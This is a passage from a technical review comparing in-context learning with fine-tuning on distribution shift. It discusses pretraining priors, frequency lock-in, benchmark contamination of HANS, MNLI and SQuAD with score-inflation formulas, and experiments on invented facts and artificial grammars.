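| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The two larger models transferred the new labels almost perfectly, while the smaller ones lost up to 36 points. The larger models' success is evidence of learning that generalises, but the shift is very mild because SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes data. The mildness of the shift also makes the smaller models' large losses puzzling. Each condition had only 100 test items, and Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune the same models for comparison.

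### What pretraining has to cover

If demonstrations select a task from a prior, robustness should depend on how much weight pretraining gave to unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a version of this for an ideal Bayesian model. After $T$ examples of a true task $\theta^*$, the expected distance between the inferred task and the true one is at most

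$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\ln\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T} + O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{T}\right).$$

- $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the pretraining tasks at the true task.
- $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the chosen measure of distance.

As in the toy case, the bound depends on the prior through its logarithm. The shape of the distribution matters a lot for unusual tasks. Suppose a single number describes each task, and the true task lies ten standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, $\ln(1/\pi)$ is about 51. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails, it is about 9.7. The main term of the bound therefore reaches the same size with about a fifth as many examples under the t-distribution.

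Azizian and Hasan show that a model needs more pretraining tasks to learn a heavy-tailed task distribution well. When they trained small transformers on linear regression, heavy-tailed distributions gave better results under large shifts and worse results under small ones, and the advantage disappeared when there were few pretraining tasks. This is difficult to apply directly to web text, because nobody knows its distribution of tasks.

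The bound is infinite for a task with zero weight. Consistent with this, slides from a Princeton University lecture on Xie and colleagues' work report that in-context learning failed on prompts built from random concepts absent from pretraining.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that trained networks can do better than the ideal Bayesian model suggests. They trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples. Each function had ten weights, which together correspond to a point on a sphere. They trained the networks only on points within a certain angle of a fixed "pole" and tested them on the whole sphere.

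When training covered less than about 120 degrees around the pole, the networks did well only in or near their training region. Above that angle, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the side left out of training. The ideal Bayesian model for those training tasks can't do this, because it never infers a function that its prior gives no weight. The networks had evidently learned a more general method, and they were about as accurate as ordinary least-squares regression.

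In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees of the pole contains about 94% of the sphere, so the networks had little left to extrapolate to. However, the change happened at about the same angle in three dimensions, where that region covers only 75% of the sphere.

With few examples, the specialised networks beat least-squares regression on tasks like those in training. A strong prior thus made them more accurate on familiar tasks and less accurate on unfamiliar ones, much as fine-tuning on MNLI does for BERT. Goddard and colleagues note that networks in other studies failed under different shifts, for instance when the test functions were orthogonal to all the training functions.

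Unfamiliar instructions are a separate problem from unfamiliar tasks. For a task that pretraining covered, Tong and colleagues derive an error bound that behaves roughly like

$$\beta\,e^{-\alpha N + c}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $\alpha$ measures how well each one distinguishes the intended task from the alternatives, and $c$ is the penalty for unfamiliar wording. If the same unfamiliar instruction applies throughout, $c$ is fixed and enough demonstrations outweigh it. If each demonstration has its own unfamiliar instruction, $c$ can grow as fast as the evidence from the demonstrations. The bound applies to an idealised model, and a real model has additional error that demonstrations may not remove.

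One test of this used Qwen3-235B on addition problems. When every demonstration had a multiplication sign but gave the sum as its answer, Qwen's confidence in the correct digits gradually stabilized. When each demonstration had a randomly chosen wrong sign, the model's confidence still fluctuated with up to 50 demonstrations. Multiplication signs are common in pretraining, so this is only an analogy for instructions that a model has never seen.

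Tong and colleagues argue that a model can still carry out a task that has no weight in its prior if somebody breaks the task into familiar steps. They had Llama-3.2-3B add seven-digit numbers using six-digit addition and other simple operations. This worked better than a plan that required further seven-digit additions, and that second plan did worse than answering directly. The team had trained the model on the steps of the better plan, so the result shows that familiar steps help, but not that a model can find them by itself.

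### Frequencies that demonstrations did not correct

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on a different kind of problem. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B generate artificial records that resemble real tables of card transactions, census data and bank customers. A good generator should produce each occupation, for example, about as often as it occurs in the real table. They measured the mismatch with the total variation distance,

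$$\frac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of value $x$ in the real and generated records. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when the two have no values in common. The table gives the average over all categorical columns for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Data | 100 demonstrations | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Records used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | 0.378 | 0.065 | 129,668 |
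| Census | 0.153 | 0.034 | 3,256 |
| Bank customers | 0.147 | 0.032 | 1,116 |

Fine-tuning cut the mismatch by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8, though it used at least eleven times as many records. With 100 demonstrations, all eight columns with 12 or more possible values still had a distance of at least 0.21 for both models.

The limited number of demonstrations doesn't fully explain this. For five of these columns, copying the frequencies in 100 random records would give an expected distance of 0.12 to 0.14, while the prompted models' distances ranged from 0.21 to 0.58. The models therefore didn't make full use of the information in their prompts.

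Pelusi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to frequencies the models learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but instruction-tuned models may also be bad at producing varied random output. The team acknowledges that testing models without instruction tuning would help separate these explanations.

The prompted models also produced no fraudulent transactions in any sample of 10,000, where about 58 would be expected. The fine-tuned Qwen model produced about nine. Fraud is so rare in the data that 100 random demonstrations contain no case of it about 56% of the time, although the prompt stated how common it is.

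Mistral-7B gained less from fine-tuning, and up to 43% of its attempts were invalid, excluding one setting where it produced no valid records. The experiment doesn't test robustness to shifted data either. It does show that what a prompted model learned in pretraining, which can protect it from shortcuts in its examples, can also keep it from adopting correct information in them.

### Telling better learning from a better starting point

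To show that prompting learns in a more general way, an experiment has to separate what the examples add from what the model could do without them. One way is to give the same examples to the same model by both methods, and compare the improvement over zero-shot prompting on shifted data with the improvement on familiar data:

$$\frac{A_{\text{out}}(\text{examples}) - A_{\text{out}}(\text{zero-shot})}{A_{\text{in}}(\text{examples}) - A_{\text{in}}(\text{zero-shot})}$$

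Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on familiar data and 55% on shifted data without examples, and that both methods raise its score on familiar data to 80%. If in-context learning reaches 70% on shifted data and fine-tuning reaches 62%, the ratios of the gain on shifted data to the gain on familiar data are 0.75 and 0.35, and the model has learned something more general through in-context learning. If in-context learning stays at 55% and fine-tuning falls to 50%, in-context learning is still more robust, but only because it left the model's score on shifted data unchanged. A fair comparison requires both methods to reach the same score on familiar data, for example by using an earlier fine-tuning checkpoint.

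When Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, it gained 33 points on MNLI and lost 8 on HANS, a ratio of about −0.23. They did not test the same model with demonstrations, so there is no in-context learning ratio to compare with this one.

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning is cleaner when pretraining can't supply the answer, because both methods then start near chance accuracy. Meaningless labels remove some of the advantage from pretraining, and an invented rule can remove nearly all of it. The examples should also contain a shortcut that usually works, along with enough exceptions to identify the real rule. Without those exceptions, the examples don't determine which rule is right, and a good score on the shifted test may again come from pretraining.

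The artificial-language experiment in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* comes close to this design, but fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the training language, so the two methods were not matched on familiar data. If fine-tuning had been stopped early enough to match in-context learning on that language, the fine-tuned model might have done worse than in-context learning on the altered languages, which would favour the learning hypothesis, or just as well, which would count against it.

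## Contaminated challenge sets and tests built from invented material

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. HANS, PAWS, MNLI and SQuAD were all public by 2019, so almost any current model could have been pretrained on them. If a prompted model has memorized the answers to a challenge set, a high score on it is not evidence of robustness.

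### How test items get into training data

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and many benchmarks reuse material that was already online, so a crawler can collect test items without finding the benchmark itself. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traced copies of test items to individual pages. It found an item from AIME, a mathematics competition, on the site that publishes the exams, and one from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, on a site that records proposed changes to software.

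Items that people write from scratch are less likely to be contaminated. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination in 29.1% of MMLU and 45.8% of C-Eval, which both draw on academic exams, but in only 1.1% of Winogrande, whose writers avoided internet sources. The answer often appeared alongside the question. Contamination also grew from 2017–2020 to 2020–2023, so a test that was clean for an older model may not be clean for a newer one.

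Test data can also enter training sets through code repositories, where researchers often publish labeled datasets alongside their code. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors. According to these reports, The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, contains items from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

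Developers can also add test data through instruction tuning. According to one of the reports, xP3, a collection of prompts for many tasks, includes validation data from a translation benchmark. A collection can even spoil a challenge set without containing any of its test items, and a search for those items would not reveal the problem. BERT did far better on PAWS once its training data included other PAWS pairs, so PAWS is no longer out-of-distribution for a model whose instruction tuning included such pairs.

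### What is known about HANS, PAWS, MNLI and SQuAD

Sainz and colleagues list a dataset as contaminated if a contributor found any of its test or development items to be contaminated. Two other papers measured the overlap between language inference datasets and training data. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, searched the pretraining data of two models they had trained, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model.

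| Test set | Where contributors reported it | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | no report | little or none in the data of the 8- and 70-billion models |
| PAWS | C4, the Pile, OSCAR, RedPajama | not measured in these two papers |
| MNLI | the same four collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each time as part of GLUE | 21% of premises and 1–4% of long hypotheses in OLMo 2's data |
| SQuAD (version 2) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, PaLM, GLaM, FLAN | not measured in these two papers |
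| SquadShifts | C4, the Pile, OSCAR, RedPajama | not measured in these two papers |

Some of these entries may mean very little, because GLUE contains several tasks, so a report about it need not concern MNLI, and the share of test items found can be tiny. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large collections for 82 test sets and counted an item only if all its input texts occurred in one document. Only 15 of the 82 sets had at least 5% of their items in any collection. However, RedPajama contained more than half the items from eight of those 15. RTE, which Mosbach and colleagues used, was one of the contaminated sets.

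It also matters which part of an item the model has seen. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which most pretraining collections include, so a match may cover the passage but not the question or the answer. MNLI's premises also come from existing texts, but annotators wrote the hypotheses, so the low figure for hypotheses is better evidence about contamination than the higher one for premises. The gap is wider in ANLI, where Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the premises of 72% and 71% of the items in the first two rounds, but again only 1–4% of the long hypotheses.

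*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes training data that contains only a test's inputs from training data that also contains the labels. If the labels are included, the test is no longer suitable for evaluating the model. Inputs alone can still distort a result, but they don't give the model the answer.

### What detection misses

Most contamination searches look for an exact match, such as 13 consecutive words, 50 characters or a complete item, so they miss paraphrases and copies in a different format. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who looked up two 13-word sequences per text, give the example of reformatted copies in code repositories.

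HANS is especially hard to find this way because its sentences are short. "The doctor near the actor danced" has six words, so a search for 13 consecutive words cannot match it. Madaan and colleagues searched for sequences of eight tokens, which would often have to run from the premise into the hypothesis. That search could miss a copy with a label or other text between the two sentences. A model can also master HANS without seeing exact copies. BERT did so by training on other sentences of the same kind, which a search for the test items would not have found.

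When a developer keeps the training data private, researchers have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried two such methods and found problems with both:

- **Guessing a hidden word.** They hid one word of each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. In tasks with two sentences, it succeeded 43–70% of the time, which looks like memorisation. But the hidden word often occurred in the other sentence, where the model could simply copy it. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, success fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark stood out.
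- **Looking for unsurprising text.** This method checks how probable the model finds the least likely tokens of an item, on the theory that familiar text contains fewer surprises. For the 32-billion version of OLMo 3, the first two rounds of ANLI scored highest. These are the rounds whose Wikipedia passages are in OLMo's data, so the method probably detected the passages rather than the test items.

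Another approach is to estimate whether contamination has raised the score. Madaan and colleagues gave each item a contamination score, the percentage of its tokens that belong to a matching sequence. They then calculated the estimated performance gain by subtracting the model's accuracy on the clean items from its accuracy on all items. This gain was close to zero for HANS, MNLI and SNLI.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. At this stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored no better than chance on those three tests, so most of the evidence comes from the larger model. The method also needs enough clean items for comparison, but nearly every ANLI item had some overlap, and the few clean ones gave erratic results.

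A contamination result for one model also does not carry over to another. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) applied the same measure to 13 benchmarks. For eight, it classed more than half the items on average as contaminated in the training data of the first Llama models. The Pile, another training dataset, had less contamination. For three mathematics and programming benchmarks, it had no contamination that raised scores, while Llama's data had a substantial amount. Comparing two models on the same test can therefore be unfair.

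### How much contamination changes a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test items and has accuracy $a$ on the rest. Its score is

$$S = c + (1-c)\,a.$$

If a model has memorised 30% of the items ($c = 0.30$) and its true accuracy is 65% ($a = 0.65$), it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.755, or 75.5%. The gain of 10.5 points equals $c(1-a)$, because memorisation only helps on items the model would otherwise have got wrong. Weaker models therefore gain more, with the same 30% adding 15 points to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 50% but only 6 points if it is 80%.

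The effect on robustness depends on which test is contaminated. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% on ordinary data and 65% on shifted data:

| 30% memorised in | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither test | 80.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| the shifted test | 80.0 | 75.5 | 4.5 |
| the ordinary test | 86.0 | 65.0 | 21.0 |
| both tests | 86.0 | 75.5 | 10.5 |

Contamination of a challenge set makes a model look more robust than it is, while contamination of the ordinary test makes it look less so. Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as the ordinary test, so if GPT-3 had memorised answers from SQuAD, their comparison would have understated its effective robustness. If the same fraction $c$ of each test is contaminated, the measured drop in score between them is multiplied by $1-c$.

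The formula assumes that a model remembers every answer it has seen. If it recalls only a share $r$ of them, the score is

$$S = rc + (1-rc)\,a.$$

With $r$ = 0.2, the 75.5% in the first example becomes 67.1%, about 2 points above the true accuracy. If models rarely recall the answers or never saw them, we would expect large overlaps to produce little or no gain in score, as with MNLI.

The formula can also rule out heavy memorisation in some earlier results. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiment, the prompted OPT models with up to 6.7 billion weights scored about 50% on HANS. A model that remembered 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 65%, so these models can't have remembered many of them.

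Contamination is harder to rule out for Code-Davinci-002 because OpenAI has not published its training data. The model scored 42.2% on the constituent items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so if it had memorised the same share of every item type, that share could be at most 42.2%. This is a loose limit, but the model's very uneven scores across the three rules suggest differences in ability more than wholesale memorisation.

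### Why using the same model for both methods is not enough

Comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model may not control for contamination. Both versions were exposed to the same test items, but they may not retain them equally well, because fine-tuning changes the weights that store any memorized items and prompting does not.

Suppose again that 30% of the shifted test was in the pretraining data, and that the prompted and fine-tuned models both have a true accuracy of 65%. If the prompted model recalls all those answers and the fine-tuned model recalls none, they score 75.5% and 65%. The prompted model seems 10.5 points more accurate, although the two are equally good at the task. If fine-tuning removes only half the recall, the apparent advantage is about 5 points.

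The bias could also go the other way. A dataset file lists premise, hypothesis and label in a fixed format, and fine-tuning on that format might make a model more likely to produce labels it has memorised.

The closest support for loss of recall is indirect because it concerns general language understanding, not memory of test answers. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* notes that fine-tuning can make a model partly forget this understanding, while in-context learning retains it. A direct test would add some invented items with their answers to a model's pretraining data, leave out equally difficult ones, and compare the model's advantage on the added items under fine-tuning and in-context learning. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

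### New items written in MNLI's style

Another way to separate memory from other explanations is to write test items that no model can have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries created after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote the hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions to annotators, and the other avoided known giveaways, such as a "not" that signals a contradiction. After volunteers checked the labels, there were 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second.

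They then deleted every noun from both sentences. Few people could solve what is left, so a model that still answers correctly must be remembering the item or using some surviving cue. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - g}{s_{\text{original}} - g},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%. In a second test, they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never". These are the results for five of the eight models:

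| Share kept (%) | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, no cues | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |

Memory cannot explain these results. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on MNLI-style items than on the others. Removing the small words reversed this advantage in the seven models tested that way. The models evidently use cues in the wording of the hypothesis. Some caution is needed because the hypotheses without cues were also longer, and most items had a single annotator.

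On the original datasets, the team compared items whose premises were in OLMo's data with the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a difference distinguishable from zero, where about four would be expected by chance, and the seven differences were not all in the same direction. Models therefore did not handle missing words noticeably better when the premises were familiar.

The study also provides a rough comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. When nouns were removed from MNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance performance, and four prompted open models kept 47–70%. On ANLI, RoBERTa kept 24% and the prompted models kept 14–29%. Prompted models can apparently use MNLI's cues nearly as well as a model trained on MNLI. This is consistent with GPT-3's reliance on shortcuts in parts of HANS.

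### Invented facts in the prompt or in the training data

New sentences rule out memorised answers, but a model can still use its knowledge of the world to interpret them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* kept most of that knowledge from helping by testing Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts. The model received texts containing these facts either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

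One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the training text always gives the name before the description. In the test, the model is given the description and must choose the correct name from four options. An earlier paper had already published this dataset, but Gemini had evidently not memorised the answers, because it scored near chance without the training text.

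With the facts in its prompt, Gemini got nearly every question right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got almost none right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In the training text, other celebrities' names came after their descriptions, so the model had learned to produce those names and favored them whatever the question was.

The advantage of in-context learning was smaller in most other tests:

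- **Comparisons between invented things.** The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning did better, but by less than with the celebrities. Part of the reason may be the nonsense words, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made in-context learning much worse.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning did much better than fine-tuning.
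- **A larger body of knowledge.** The team took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense. In-context learning did somewhat better overall. On categories about which the model had learned only one fact, the parent category, it gained very little. Using the equivalent in ordinary words, a model that knows only that a wren is a bird has to infer that it has wings.

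For the largest datasets, the prompt included only about an eighth of the documents, because the model handled very long prompts poorly. Leaving out the rest probably reduced in-context learning performance only slightly, since the documents repeated many facts.

The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a language model draw inferences from the training texts in its prompt, then adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. With them, fine-tuning matched in-context learning on the celebrities and often beat it elsewhere. One of the prompts asked for rephrasings and included examples of reversed statements, which helps explain the improvement, since fine-tuning then included direct practice on the kind of statement in the test. The weights can therefore store reversed facts, and plain fine-tuning fails on reversals because the training text states each fact in only one direction.

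All these results come from one model family. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with in-context learning than with ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, so the advantage of in-context learning seems to require a fairly capable model.

### Invented grammars

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on a different kind of invented material, strings from artificial languages. In one of these languages, a string consists of short blocks of digits. One block is either "3 1" or "1 2 3", another is "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third is "8 7" or "9 8 7". Higher-level rules determine the order of the blocks. Each step in generating a string is a choice between two equally likely options. One example string required 23 choices, so its probability is $0.5^{23}$, about one in 8.4 million. A model is very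 unlikely to have seen many such strings in pretraining.

Loss on new strings doesn't reliably measure how well a model has learned the language. Only a prompted model reads other strings first, so its loss isn't comparable to a fine-tuned model's. A model can also assign a low loss to both valid and invalid strings.

The team therefore tested whether a model can tell valid strings from invalid ones:

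1. Take valid strings that the model has not seen.
2. Add, delete or replace one symbol to make an invalid version, and confirm with a parser that the grammar doesn't allow it.
3. Compute the model's loss on all the strings.
4. Calculate how often a valid string has a lower loss than an invalid one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s_{\text{valid}}) < \text{loss}(s_{\text{invalid}})\big).$$

Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. Each method's valid and invalid strings get the same input format, so the comparison between the methods is fair.

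Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning results varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning did better on the training language in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples, though a few models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, came close to it with in-context learning. Adding examples to the prompt eventually stopped helping, even in models with room for far longer prompts.

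For the out-of-distribution test, the team changed one to five rules of the grammar, for instance by allowing the block "1 3 2". The two methods tied here, but both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

This tie is weak evidence about robustness. The training strings contain no sign that the rules will change, or how, so a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should treat "1 3 2" as an error. In HANS, by contrast, entailment means the same thing as in MNLI, so a model that had learned entailment properly would succeed on both.

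Invented grammars also don't remove every influence of pretraining. Replacing the digits with tokens that models rarely encounter in pretraining made in-context learning much worse but hardly affected fine-tuning. The prompted models still depended on familiar symbols, even though the strings were new to them.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on MNLI, where the "valid" version of an item had the right label and the "invalid" version had a wrong one. Fine-tuning led across genres too, whereas the two methods had tied on altered grammars. The researchers suggest that genre is a poor way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution data, since changing it made little difference to the comparison.

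They also suspect contamination, because Qwen2.5-7B did much better than the other models on MNLI and was released six years after the dataset. This is possible, but Qwen2.5-7B was also the best in-context learner on the artificial language, which contamination can hardly explain. It may just be a better model, or have been trained more on similar tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the Gemini study, one sentence of the training text answers each question about a celebrity, so a prompted model can find that sentence and reverse it. No single string in the grammar study contains the rules of the grammar, so the model has to combine evidence from many strings, and repeated weight updates are well suited to that.

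Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, explain the first part in more detail. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model for questions in the same form, such as whom Plato taught, but the model can't reliably answer who taught Aristotle. With the sentence in its prompt, the same model can answer either question. They therefore propose retrieving relevant training texts and adding them to the prompt. On this account, prompting has an advantage when the prompt contains the needed fact, but a prompt made up of a few MNLI pairs and a new HANS item rarely does.

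An exploratory experiment in the Gemini study supports this division. The model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, which is closer to learning a grammar than to recalling a fact. In-context learning was generally better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. The choice of models may also matter, since the grammar study used no instruction-tuned models and none as large as the best current ones.

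Neither study included a shortcut of the kind found in natural text. The closest case is the fine-tuned Gemini model's preference for names it had learned to produce, which prompting avoided. That preference comes from how often a name was the right output, whereas the word-overlap rule depends on a relation between two sentences. We can't infer from a model's ability to reverse a fact or recognise a valid string whether it will ignore word overlap when grammar contradicts it.

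Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items address the question more directly, because they use ordinary language and come in versions with and without known cues. But the team tested only prompted models on them. Fine-tuning the same open models on MNLI and testing them on these items would show whether prompted or fine-tuned models rely more on the cues, since neither could have memorized the answers.
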